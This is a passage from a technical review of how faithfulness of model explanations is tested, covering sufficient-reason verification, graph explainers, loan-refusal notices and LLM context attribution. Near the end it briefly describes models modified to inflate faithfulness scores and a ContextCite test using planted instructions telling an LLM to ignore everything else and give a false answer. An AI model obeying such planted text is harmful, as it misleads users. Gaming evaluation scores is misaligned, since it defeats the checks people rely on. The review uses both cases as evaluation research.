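In the third row the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the smaller network whether the third input is enough. The algorithm then looks for a specific input that might change the class and runs it through the original network. If the class changes, the feature being tested has to stay in the rationale. Otherwise the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and checks again, as in the last row.

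Bassan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They also used the verifier to check rationales from Anchors and SIS, two methods that don't formally verify sufficiency.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image, standard search | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Seconds per image, merged neurons | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |
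| Features kept at time limit, standard search | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Features kept at time limit, merged neurons | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Anchors rationales that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS rationales that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The new search is clearly better than the standard one, but it still takes nearly three hours for one traffic sign. The rationales are also large. The 204-pixel rationales for MNIST cover about a quarter of the image, although the 100-second time limit probably stopped many searches before they reached a minimal rationale.

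### What the proof covers

A robust sufficient reason guarantees that no change to the other features, within the chosen distance, can alter this network's predicted class. The probability of that class could still fall, for example from 0.99 to just above one half.

The distance ε largely determines what the rationale means. If ε is small, the rest of the image barely changes, and the network can still use it. If the network keeps its prediction under every change of that size, even an empty rationale is sufficient. That shows the network is stable at that distance but doesn't identify the evidence for the prediction. If ε is large enough to allow any image, the proof must cover inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the rationale may have to grow to prevent odd behaviour on them.

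Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested rationales on CIFAR-10 while letting each pixel change by up to 0.12. SIS rationales covered 0.87 per cent of the image and remained sufficient in 84.6 per cent of cases. Rationales from a gradient-based search covered 60.7 per cent and remained sufficient in 92.4 per cent. The larger rationales were about 70 times the size but were sufficient less than eight percentage points more often, which suggests that many of these predictions were stable enough to survive whatever the rationale contained.

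The same paper reports a robust sufficiency of 97.5 per cent for Anchors on MNIST, compared with 25 per cent in the table above. The papers use different networks and their settings may differ in other ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the type of test probably explains part of the gap. Bassan, Eliav and Gur use an adversarial attack, which adjusts the free pixels step by step to try to change the prediction. The attack can fail even when such a change exists, so its failure is weaker evidence of sufficiency than a verifier's proof that there is none.

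### Training a network to return sufficient reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur's sufficient subset training (SST) avoids the computationally heavy search by training a network with two outputs, a prediction and a score for each feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the rationale. The network then runs again with the other features changed. The training loss is the sum of the usual prediction error, a penalty if the second run doesn't give the original class, and a penalty on the total of the feature scores.

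Features outside the rationale can take a fixed value, random values or values chosen by an attack, depending on which version of sufficiency the user wants. SST trains the network to satisfy the chosen version and then measures how often it does on new inputs, but doesn't prove that the rationales are sufficient.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur used two text datasets, IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. They replaced the words outside the rationale with the mask token or with random words. In the table, "size" is the percentage of the text in the rationale, and "same class" is the percentage of predictions that stayed the same after the replacement.

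| Method and replacement | IMDB size | IMDB same class | SNLI size | SNLI same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, mask token | 1.1 | 39.6 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| SIS, mask token | 22.6 | 97.9 | 12.7 | 49.3 |
| SST, mask token | 29.0 | 98.1 | 39.0 | 95.9 |
| Anchors, random words | 1.1 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 35.2 |
| SIS, random words | 22.6 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 44.8 |
| SST, random words | 49.7 | 95.7 | 53.7 | 95.4 |

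SST had the highest sufficiency in every column, and accuracy on the full texts fell by less than one point. But its rationales were the largest, and on IMDB with the mask token it was only 0.2 points ahead of SIS. The comparison also favours SST because SST trains its own classifier to keep its predictions under the replacement used in the test, while Anchors and SIS explain an ordinary classifier.

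The two rationales of about half the text may be a poor measure of how many words the model needs. In a separate experiment on MNIST, Bassan, Eliav and Gur reduced the size penalty almost to nothing, and the rationales ended up covering 50 per cent of the image. They attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, because random initial scores put about half the features above it and training then hardly changes those scores. If something similar happened with the random-word text models, their rationales contain many words that training put little pressure on the model to remove.

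A very small rationale may preserve the prediction because the choice of features itself encodes the class. On MNIST, SST selected 0.65 per cent of the image, or about five pixels, and the predicted class stayed the same in 99.1 per cent of cases when the other pixels were replaced with random values. The same network chose the pixels and learned to classify from them, so it could have learned to encode the digit in its choice of pixels.

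### When the smallest sufficient subgraph scores zero

A rationale can be sufficient without being necessary, and for graphs, a score that combines the two properties can then fall to zero. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues analyse the smallest subgraphs that get the same label as the full graph, which they call trivial explanations. They prove that several self-explaining GNNs, including GSAT, reach their lowest loss exactly when they return these subgraphs. The proof assumes that the predictor correctly labels every graph it receives, which excludes the label codes discussed earlier.

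A model that answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge will answer "yes" for a triangle. Any single edge of the triangle is a trivial explanation, and it is perfectly sufficient because the model would answer "yes" from that edge alone. Deleting the edge leaves two others, so the answer stays "yes" and the necessity score is 0. The faithfulness score used earlier, the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, is therefore also 0.

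This model is an OR over the edges. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, in general, a rationale has non-zero necessity only if it shares something with every minimal sufficient rationale. In the triangle, each edge is a minimal sufficient rationale, so only the full triangle can score above zero. The single edge is arguably the better explanation, but the combined score, like the characterization score, penalizes rationales too heavily when evidence is duplicated. Reporting the edge's perfect sufficiency and zero necessity separately would correctly show users that it is enough but replaceable.

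A more serious weakness of trivial explanations is that they can be the same for models that follow different rules. A second model, for example, answers "yes" if every node has at least one edge. For the triangle, its trivial explanations are again the single edges, because an edge and its two end nodes satisfy this rule. The two models have the same trivial explanations whenever both answer "yes".

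The two models give different results if we require the answer to stay the same for every graph between the rationale and the full graph. Azzolin and colleagues call a minimal rationale that meets this requirement a prime implicant, and the Extension Sufficiency Test samples from the same set of graphs. A single edge still passes for the first model but fails for the second, because adding the third node without its edges creates an isolated node. The second model's prime implicants in the triangle are therefore pairs of edges, which reach all three nodes.

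Explanations of negative answers can be even more misleading. Suppose a graph has three nodes and one edge, and the second model outputs "no" because the third node is isolated. A user would expect to see that node in the explanation, but any node is isolated when it is the only one in the graph, so each of the three is an equally valid trivial explanation.

Prime implicants describe this model better, but they take a lot of computation to find and can be large. In a graph of 30 nodes, a prime implicant for "no isolated node" needs at least 15 edges, because each edge reaches only two nodes. Azzolin and colleagues prove that trivial explanations of a "yes" are also prime implicants when the task is to detect a pattern, such as an NO2 group in a molecule. Small subgraphs therefore suit these tasks better than tasks that depend on every part of the graph.

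### Exact minimal deletions

Researchers can also look for the smallest deletion that changes a prediction. An exact search becomes practical if it deletes large units. *RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) explains GNNs for graphs with several types of edge, such as a network of papers linked by shared authors and shared keywords. Its search deletes all edges of one or more types, rather than single edges. With ten types there are 1,024 combinations, which took about ten seconds to test. The search returns the smallest combination that changes the prediction, or reports that none exists.

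On the three main datasets, deleting edge types could change only 17 to 34 per cent of the correct predictions. An explainer that had to name an edge type for every paper would therefore often have named one that wasn't necessary. The guarantee also depends on the operation, which Yao and Zhao call deletion. In the terms used earlier it is silencing, because the attention weights stay the same.

If deleting a combination of edges changes the prediction, a second stage restores those edges one at a time and keeps each restoration if the prediction remains changed. The search ends when restoring any single deleted edge would undo the change. The result might still not be the smallest deletion, because restoring two edges together can have a different effect from restoring either alone. In cases small enough to test every possibility, the result matched the minimum 85 per cent of the time and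 was one edge too large in the rest. On full-sized problems, the search finished within its computing limit for only 35 to 83 per cent of the successful explanations.

Some predictions on the ACM dataset changed when the search removed one type of edge but not when it removed both types. Deleting more edges can therefore undo the effect of a smaller deletion. A robust sufficient reason, however, stays sufficient as features are added, because fixing another feature only narrows the set of inputs the proof has to cover.

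Yao and Zhao's comparison with other explainers also shows that average size can be misleading. On ACM, NSEG deleted the smallest share of nearby edges, 13.9 per cent on average, but changed almost none of the predictions. RACE deleted 17.6 per cent of the edges and changed 22.4 per cent of the predictions. A version of RACE without the search over edge types changed fewer predictions, but on the papers where both versions changed the prediction, it deleted only 3.3 per cent of the edges, while RACE deleted 10.7 per cent.

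## Why do faithfulness tests disagree, and how can a test be checked?

Most faithfulness tests have three parts. Someone has to choose which changes to make to the input, how to measure the model's response to each change, and how to combine the measurements into one score. Azzolin and colleagues wrote the common graph scores in roughly this form in 2025. Shanklin and colleagues did the same for eight scores used on rationales and importance values:

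$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

Here *e* is the explanation, ω is one change to the input, ν describes which changes occur and how often, ℓ measures the response, and 𝒜 combines the results. The table shows how some scores fit this notation.

| Score | Change to the input | Measurement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | delete the whole complement | fall in probability | a single change |
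| Robust Fid− | delete random edges of the complement | fall in probability | mean |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | any deletion from the complement | change in output | maximum |
| Faithfulness correlation | replace random sets of features | fall in probability, paired with the set's total importance | correlation |

ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input. Each of the three parts can cause tests to disagree. For example, two tests that make different changes, such as deleting an edge and silencing it, can give the same rationale different scores.

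### One rationale, opposite scores

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, the same rationale can score as perfectly sufficient under one set of changes and as insufficient as possible under another.

In the graph with three red and two blue nodes, for example, the coloured-node model's green-node rationale is perfectly sufficient if the test deletes everything outside the rationale, but deleting only the red nodes reverses the prediction.

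The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often ordinary tests disagree. To find out, Azzolin and colleagues scored three self-explaining GNNs on the artificial Motif2 graphs with two sufficiency tests. Both tests remove random edges, and one also replaces the complement with that of another graph. Higher scores are better, and the ± figures show the variation over five training runs.

| Model | Familiar graphs, replacement | Familiar graphs, removal | Shifted graphs, replacement | Shifted graphs, removal |
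|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

On the familiar graphs, LECI ranks first under replacement and GSAT ranks first under removal. On the shifted graphs, CIGA ranks first under replacement and LECI ranks first under removal. These reversals are weak evidence, because the top two models are never more than three points apart. Changing the graphs has a larger effect. Under replacement, CIGA moves from last on the familiar graphs to first on the shifted ones.

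Azzolin and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing the test's settings, so a bank that certifies its own explanations should disclose those settings. Disclosure may not be enough, since the bank could run twenty tests and publish only the one with the best score. It would also have to choose the test before seeing the scores.

### Three scores with three winners

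Shanklin and colleagues show that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can disagree even about a simple model. Infidelity treats each feature's importance value as a prediction of how far the model's output will fall when that feature is removed, and averages the squared errors.

In their example, rescaled here to probabilities, the model gives its predicted class a probability of 1 when four features, A to D, are present. Removing A alone lowers this by 0.60, B by 0.15, C by 0.10 and D by 0.05. Three explanations assign different importance values to the features, and each explanation's rationale consists of the two features it scores highest.

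| Importance of A, B, C, D | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A different explanation does best on each score. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing any one feature, yet the model's probability is only 0.05 when it receives just that explanation's top two features. Adding a feature never lowers the model's probability, so the model isn't behaving erratically.

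Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scores testing different claims. Infidelity tests a claim about how much the output changes each time, comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the rationale, and sufficiency tests whether the rationale supports the output. A reader can't tell from a highlighted phrase which of these claims it is meant to support. An explanation is faithful only if its claim is accurate, so someone has to specify the claim before it can be tested.

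The choice of which claim to test should depend on how the explanation will be used. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a director's name would change a verdict needs a test of dependence. A chemist looking for a fragment that leads the model to predict toxicity wherever it occurs needs a test of sufficiency, preferably one that places the fragment in many molecules.

### Choosing the reasons for a refused loan

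Shanklin and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Wells Fargo procedure for choosing the reasons given for a loan refusal. The procedure takes the difference between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score and uses Shapley values to divide it among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

The procedure contains no explicit faithfulness test, but Shanklin and colleagues construct one that ranks notices of equal length exactly as the procedure does. The test resets random groups of factors to their reference values and correlates the fall in the applicant's risk score with the share of the notice's factors that were reset. One can then ask whether the choices behind the ranking suit a loan refusal.

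One choice that can change an explanation is the reference profile, the customer an applicant is compared with. Suppose an applicant uses 80 per cent of their credit limit and has a four-year credit history. Each percentage point of credit used adds 0.04 to the risk score, and each missing year of history adds 0.3. Compared with an excellent customer at 10 per cent and ten years, credit use contributes 2.8 and history 1.8. Compared with a barely approved customer at 60 per cent and nine years, credit use contributes 0.8 and history 1.5, so history becomes the main reason.

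Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and to show applicants where they fell short. The official interpretation of the rules includes a similar comparison, with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but it also allows a comparison with all applicants, so the law supports this choice without requiring it. The Wells Fargo procedure permits a reference near the threshold, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile.

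The other choice is how to divide a joint effect. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. The table shows the effect on three possible notices.

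| Reasons named | Shapley total | Fall in risk if both are corrected | Risk added if only these two are adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| credit use, missed payments | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| history, credit use | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The procedure chooses the best possible pair of factors if the notice is meant to name factors that are sufficient for the result. If the notice is meant to name factors the result depends on, credit use and missed payments are a better pair. Correcting credit use alone would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor the procedure chose. Because the procedure's notice omits credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check whether the lender had recorded it correctly.

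Shanklin and colleagues count this against the Shapley ranking, because the notices are also meant to help people find errors. They don't recommend ranking factors by their individual effects either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would appear harmless. They don't settle how to treat joint effects, so knowing what an explanation will be used for can rule out some tests without narrowing the choice to one.

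### When the score itself is defective

Some researchers take the harsher view that the scores disagree because some of them measure faithfulness badly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, in a 2025 study quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, called some of these scores "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

Shanklin and colleagues reply that their general form reproduces the ranking of each score they examined, so the scores must differ in what they define, not just in how accurately they are computed. This argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which correspond to claims people actually make.

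But a score can fit the general form and still be unreasonable. Sufficiency with its sign reversed also fits, even though it gives the best score to the rationale that loses the most probability. Scores that ignore padding are a less extreme case. Deleting a padded rationale may change the prediction, but the rationale would still mislead a reader who takes it as a list of what mattered.

Unfamiliar inputs can also keep a score from measuring what it is meant to measure. If a chemist wants to know how the model treats NO2 in real molecules, a test that runs the model on two isolated bonds may give the wrong answer. So even when the claim being tested suits the use, the test may not measure it. Researchers have tried several ways to check whether it does.

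### Comparing real explanations with random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measure how often a score ranks a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one. They call this diagnosticity:

$$D(F)=P\big(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v\big),$$

where *u* is more faithful than *v*, and *F* is the score under test. Since nobody knows the true order, they take *u* from an explainer such as LIME and give every word a random importance in *v*. They made 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers. The table gives average diagnosticity as a percentage, with the average number of times each score has to run the model.

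| Score | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does probability rise as more important words are added?) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removal | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of words deleted before the class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the class | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

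Chan, Kong and Liang recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which do well and need few runs. The last score does badly mainly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the class, so the real and random explanations usually get the same result, and a tie counts as a failure.

The main weakness is the assumption that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. Chan, Kong and Liang acknowledge the paradox and prove that the error in diagnosticity is no larger than the share of pairs for which the assumption fails, but nobody knows that share. If a quarter of the real explanations were worse than random, a perfect score would have a measured diagnosticity of 75 per cent, about what comprehensiveness achieved.

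The check may also favour scores that resemble the explainers. One of the explainers ranks words by how much the probability falls when each is deleted, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Random importance is also easy to beat. A rationale that encodes the label isn't random and may easily beat random words, so a score can pass this check and still rate such a rationale as faithful.

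The same weaknesses apply to Zhao and Aletras's comparison with random importances, in which their soft scores did better than the ordinary ones.

Better pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations would help in checking these tests. The label codes that Azzolin's group planted in models in 2026 provide rationales known to be unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models to obtain pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations in ordinary language. Chan, Kong and Liang suggest using models simple enough to read directly, such as linear regression, though a score that works on those may fail on a large network.

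### Checking whether a score is consistent

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, test whether a score gives consistent results, which doesn't require knowing the true explanations. They borrow their methods from psychological testing, where this consistency, called reliability, is necessary but not sufficient for a test to be valid.

They trained one network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and explained its predictions with four methods. They added an edge detector as a baseline because it marks outlines without using the network. They scored the explanations by removing the most relevant pixels first, removing the least relevant first, and correlating each pixel's importance with its individual effect. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random one.

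To see whether a score ranks the explainers in the same order on every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where *D_o* is the observed disagreement between images and *D_e* is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the order is always the same, and 0 means it is no more consistent than chance. If the observed disagreement is 0.4 and chance would give 0.5, alpha is 0.2. An explainer could then have the best average and still be a poor choice for the next image. This matters to a loan applicant, who receives one explanation and not an average.

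Tomsett and colleagues found that fidelity scores could be unreliable for individual images and sensitive to details such as the colour used to replace pixels. They also correlated different scores for the same explainer and concluded that the scores did not measure the same notion of fidelity.

That last result doesn't show that any of the scores is defective. If two scores test different claims, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, they should sometimes disagree. Alpha can also be low because one explainer really is better on some images and worse on others. A high alpha doesn't prove that a score is good, since a score that always ranked the explainer with the smallest rationales first would be consistent but measure nothing about the model.

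Tomsett and colleagues left out repeat testing because their explainers and network always gave the same output for the same input. Repeat testing does matter for scores based on random deletions. For the 20-bond molecule with four relevant bonds, robust Fid+ is 0.21, but each sample gives either 0 or 0.60. With the default 50 samples, the standard error is about 0.04, so a difference of 0.05 between two explainers on one molecule could easily be noise.

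### Planting the right answer

The tests of robust fidelity and OAR relied on known patterns, some of which researchers had planted in artificial graphs. Faber and colleagues had objected in 2021 that the model may not use the planted pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises four ways the comparison can go wrong.

- The model may treat one class as the default. If it looks only for pattern B and otherwise answers "A", pattern A plays no part in its decisions.
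- Part of a pattern may be enough, so an explainer that finds only that part is right about the model but loses marks.
- A trivial method, such as selecting the nearest neighbours, may find the pattern without using the model.
- The model may have learned the task badly, so the explainer gets the blame for the model's failure.

*DT+GNN* (2022), which builds a GNN from readable decision trees, gives an example of the first problem. The task was to distinguish graphs containing a house-shaped pattern from graphs containing a cycle. The model learned to detect the house and identified cycle graphs by its absence. No part of the cycle was evidence for the model's prediction, yet a benchmark would lower an explainer's score for leaving the cycle out.

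The second problem also affects the house pattern, which is a square with a triangular roof. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that the square or the triangle alone led to the right prediction about as well as the whole house. If the model uses only the triangle, a perfectly faithful explainer finds just the triangle's three edges, half of the six that are counted as correct.

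The paper's remedy is to search for the smallest pattern that preserves the particular GNN's prediction and use that as the correct answer. This is better than assuming the whole house motif is the correct answer, but it makes the check partly circular, because a pattern chosen for preserving the prediction will naturally score well on sufficiency.

Another option is to plant a bias in the dataset. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces MixMotif, a dataset in which the label can be predicted from a planted pattern and, to an adjustable degree, from the rest of the graph. A GNN trained on the biased version might rely on the rest of the graph instead of the pattern, and a good explanation should reveal this. This setup is closer to what a developer needs, but we still can't tell from the dataset which evidence the GNN used for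 a particular graph.

### Asking legal experts

Researchers could also compare a score with expert opinion. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They extracted rationales with MaRC, the mask-optimising method, and with ISR, a version of Chrysostomou and Aletras's flexible method. A legal expert then judged whether the rationales for ten cases supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that there was one.

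| | Random | Attention | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Classifier's F1 from the rationale alone | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cases that failed both of the expert's criteria | – | – | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores, but the expert rejected most of its rationales. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates. A second expert had picked whole paragraphs or long passages from the same cases. These selections contained fewer words in total than MaRC's and were far more convincing.

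The faithfulness tests also disagreed. MaRC did better than ISR on normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but ROAR, which retrains the classifier, ranked attention first and ISR above MaRC. MaRC trains its masks for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which probably explains part of its lead on those two scores.

The expert judged plausibility, so the verdict can't show which score is right. The classifier had an F1 of only 0.77 and may have relied on dates and fragments, in which case MaRC's rationales are faithful and the classifier is at fault. Or the classifier may have used sensible evidence that MaRC missed. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but either is a good reason not to show the rationales to a court as legal reasons.

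The sample was also small, because expert time cost thousands of euros. Namazov and colleagues tried language models as cheaper judges. The best agreement with the expert was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which is too uncertain to justify replacing the expert.

### Using explanations to train a better model

Zhang and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps a new model cope with unfamiliar data. They reason that the true cause of a label should stay the same when other properties of the data change. For example, they train a GNN on the lightest quarter of the molecules and test it on the heavier quarters. They then train another GNN with a penalty on its sensitivity to atoms that the explainer considers irrelevant. The Explanation-Generalization Score is the relative improvement:

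$$\mathrm{EGS}=100\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{guided}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

*Acc* is accuracy on the shifted data, with equal weight for each class. A rise from 0.70 to 0.77 gives a score of 10.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. A GNN with attention improved when guided by known correct patterns, by 0.01 to 10.58 per cent across every dataset and split in their main table. On the mutagenicity data, most of the eight explainers helped less than the correct patterns, and one made the results worse on two of four splits. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because for each split they report only the best result among the other three.

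Some scores depend more on the test procedure than on the explainer. Zhang and colleagues first reduce an explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and mark every match in the data. On graphs with planted triangles, this pattern was often a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. This left no nodes to penalise, so guided training was the same as ordinary training and many explainers scored exactly zero.

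The choice of GNN also matters. With GIN, even the correct patterns reduced accuracy on two splits of one molecular dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the experts' annotations were incomplete or that the guidance conflicted with how GIN processes graphs.

A more basic limitation is that the score measures how useful the explanation is for learning the task, not whether it describes the original model. If a film-review classifier relies on a director's name, a faithful rationale contains that name. Training another model to focus on the name would probably hurt performance on films by other directors, so the explanation would score badly because it accurately showed the classifier's flaw. A chemist looking for the causes of toxicity may want this score, but an auditor of the existing model should not use it to test faithfulness.

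### Higher scores without better explanations

All of these checks assume that nobody has adapted the model to the test. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can be modified to raise its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary inputs. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on the modified model, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the unmodified one.

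This is possible because the scores depend on how the model responds to reduced inputs, which users never see in normal use. Hsia and colleagues also obtained optimal scores on EVAL-X, a measure designed to detect rationales that encode the label, using rationales that do exactly that. They take both results as examples of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, but they don't conclude that better measures are impossible.

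The result means that a score is weaker evidence when the people who built the model knew which test would be used, though it doesn't mean that published scores are usually manipulated. An outside auditor could reduce the problem by choosing the test after the developer has finalized the model, then publishing the settings with the score.

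## How do these tests fare on large language models?

To explain an answer from a large language model (LLM), some researchers select spans of the prompt, such as the sentences the answer came from. Others select a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components. Both groups test their selections by keeping or removing parts, as researchers do with classifiers.

### Asking the model for its own rationale

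The simplest way to get a rationale from an LLM is to ask for one. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to list the words they couldn't do the task without. For the film review, a model might list "tedious" and "mess". The researchers replaced the listed words with "[REDACTED]" and asked for the sentiment again in a new session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. They counted the list as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text.

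The results depended on the model and the task. Llama 2 70B did well on an entailment task and on simple questions about who is where, but not on film reviews. Mistral 7B was far better than every other model at listing the important words in film reviews.

This test checks necessity but doesn't limit the size of the rationale, so a model that redacted the whole review would pass, although Madsen and colleagues didn't see this in practice. They also discarded every wrong prediction, so the results don't cover the mistakes a developer would most want explained.

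An LLM's ability to guess missing text can also make a faithful rationale fail. Redacting "tedious mess" from the review still leaves "but the plot is a" after the praise for the photography, and a capable model can infer from "but" that the verdict is negative. The test would then count the two words as unfaithful even if the original prediction depended on them.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, limited most explanations to one word and tried to improve them by training. They redacted each input word in turn, found the word whose redaction most lowered the probability of the predicted label, and trained the model to name it. They counted an explanation as faithful if redacting the named word changed the prediction. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the share of faithful explanations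 rose from 12.0 to 30.0 per cent on a sentiment dataset and from 19.9 to 45.7 per cent on sentence pairs, but fell from 24.8 to 19.9 per cent on news topics.

These percentages look low partly because one word rarely decides a prediction. On 1,000 sentiment examples, redacting the most influential word changed the prediction in 34.2 per cent of cases. If there are two labels, that is the highest possible score for redacting a single word, so the untrained model's 12.4 per cent on the same examples was about a third of the maximum. Doi and colleagues used redaction in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to redaction.

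### Measuring a change in a generated answer

A classifier returns a few probabilities, but an LLM's answer can be several sentences long. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, measure how much less likely the original answer becomes when they delete part of the context:

$$\log P(R\mid C,Q)-\log P(R\mid C\setminus S,Q),$$

where *R* is the response, *C* the context, *Q* the question and *S* the deleted sentences. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If deleting a sentence lowers each of 20 tokens from 0.9 to 0.8, the log-probability falls by 2.36, which makes the response about ten times less likely. A 40-token response would lose twice as much, so the drops are hard to compare between responses of different lengths.

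This measure can miss a statement's dependence on the source because the model scores each statement with the preceding response in context. If an earlier sentence named a film's director, the model can repeat the name later even without the source. The measure can also exaggerate dependence. Without the source, the model might be more likely to write "Cairo is Egypt's capital" than "The capital of Egypt is Cairo", so the original wording becomes less likely even though the meaning is the same.

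The alternative is to generate a new response and compare its meaning with the original. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, prompt the LLM once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. One of their measures uses a second model to check whether each new response implies the original statement. This requires no access to probabilities, so it works on closed models such as GPT-4o mini. They call the score for the response generated without the selected sentences "comprehensiveness", and a low value is good, the reverse of the scoring in ERASER.

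Their combined score subtracts this value from the score with only the selected sentences. Like Fid_Δ, it doesn't compare the result with the full input. That comparison matters more for LLMs because the same prompt can produce different responses. If the full prompt reproduces a statement in only 70 per cent of runs, a rationale that reproduces it in 65 per cent is almost as good as it could be.

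### Finding the sentences behind an answer

ContextCite selects sentences by learning to predict the effect of deletions. It repeatedly deletes a random set of sentences, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2, and records the probability *p* of the original response. It then fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, most of them zero. The linear model predicts log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) instead of *p*, which reduces the saturation problem that affects Fid+. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

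Random deletions also assign credit to repeated evidence, much as SubgraphX's Shapley values do. If two sentences state the same fact, each affects the model's output whenever the other has been deleted.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite matched or beat the other methods they tested on question answering and summarisation. Summed attention weights came close with Llama 3 but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, a smaller model. One test measured how well each method predicted the effect of random deletions, which is what ContextCite is trained to do. A better test used planted instructions, such as one to ignore everything else and give a false answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers knew what they had planted, so this result doesn't depend on a faithfulness score.

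They also generated new answers from only the top-ranked sentences, and these were more accurate than the answers from the full context. In a sufficiency test, any change in the answer counts against the selection, even if the new answer is better. That is correct if the aim is to explain the original answer, but a selection that fails the test can still be useful for improving answers.

Rezaee and colleagues avoid running the LLM for each explanation. They train a separate network to score how well prompt and response sentences fit together, and use its scores to train the network that selects sentences. As with L2X, the selection may reflect associations learned by the scoring network rather than what the LLM used. They describe their method as observational, not causal.

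A list of spans can also leave out how the spans work together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a claim and a piece of evidence that both mention "Rodney". The match between the two mentions supports the prediction, but separate scores for each word don't show this. Sun therefore also studies explanations that score pairs of tokens or spans.

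### When the model already knows the answer

An LLM can answer some questions without the context. Suppose a user supplies a document about Egypt and asks for the capital, and the model gives "Cairo" the following probabilities.

| Context | Probability of "Cairo" |
|---|---|
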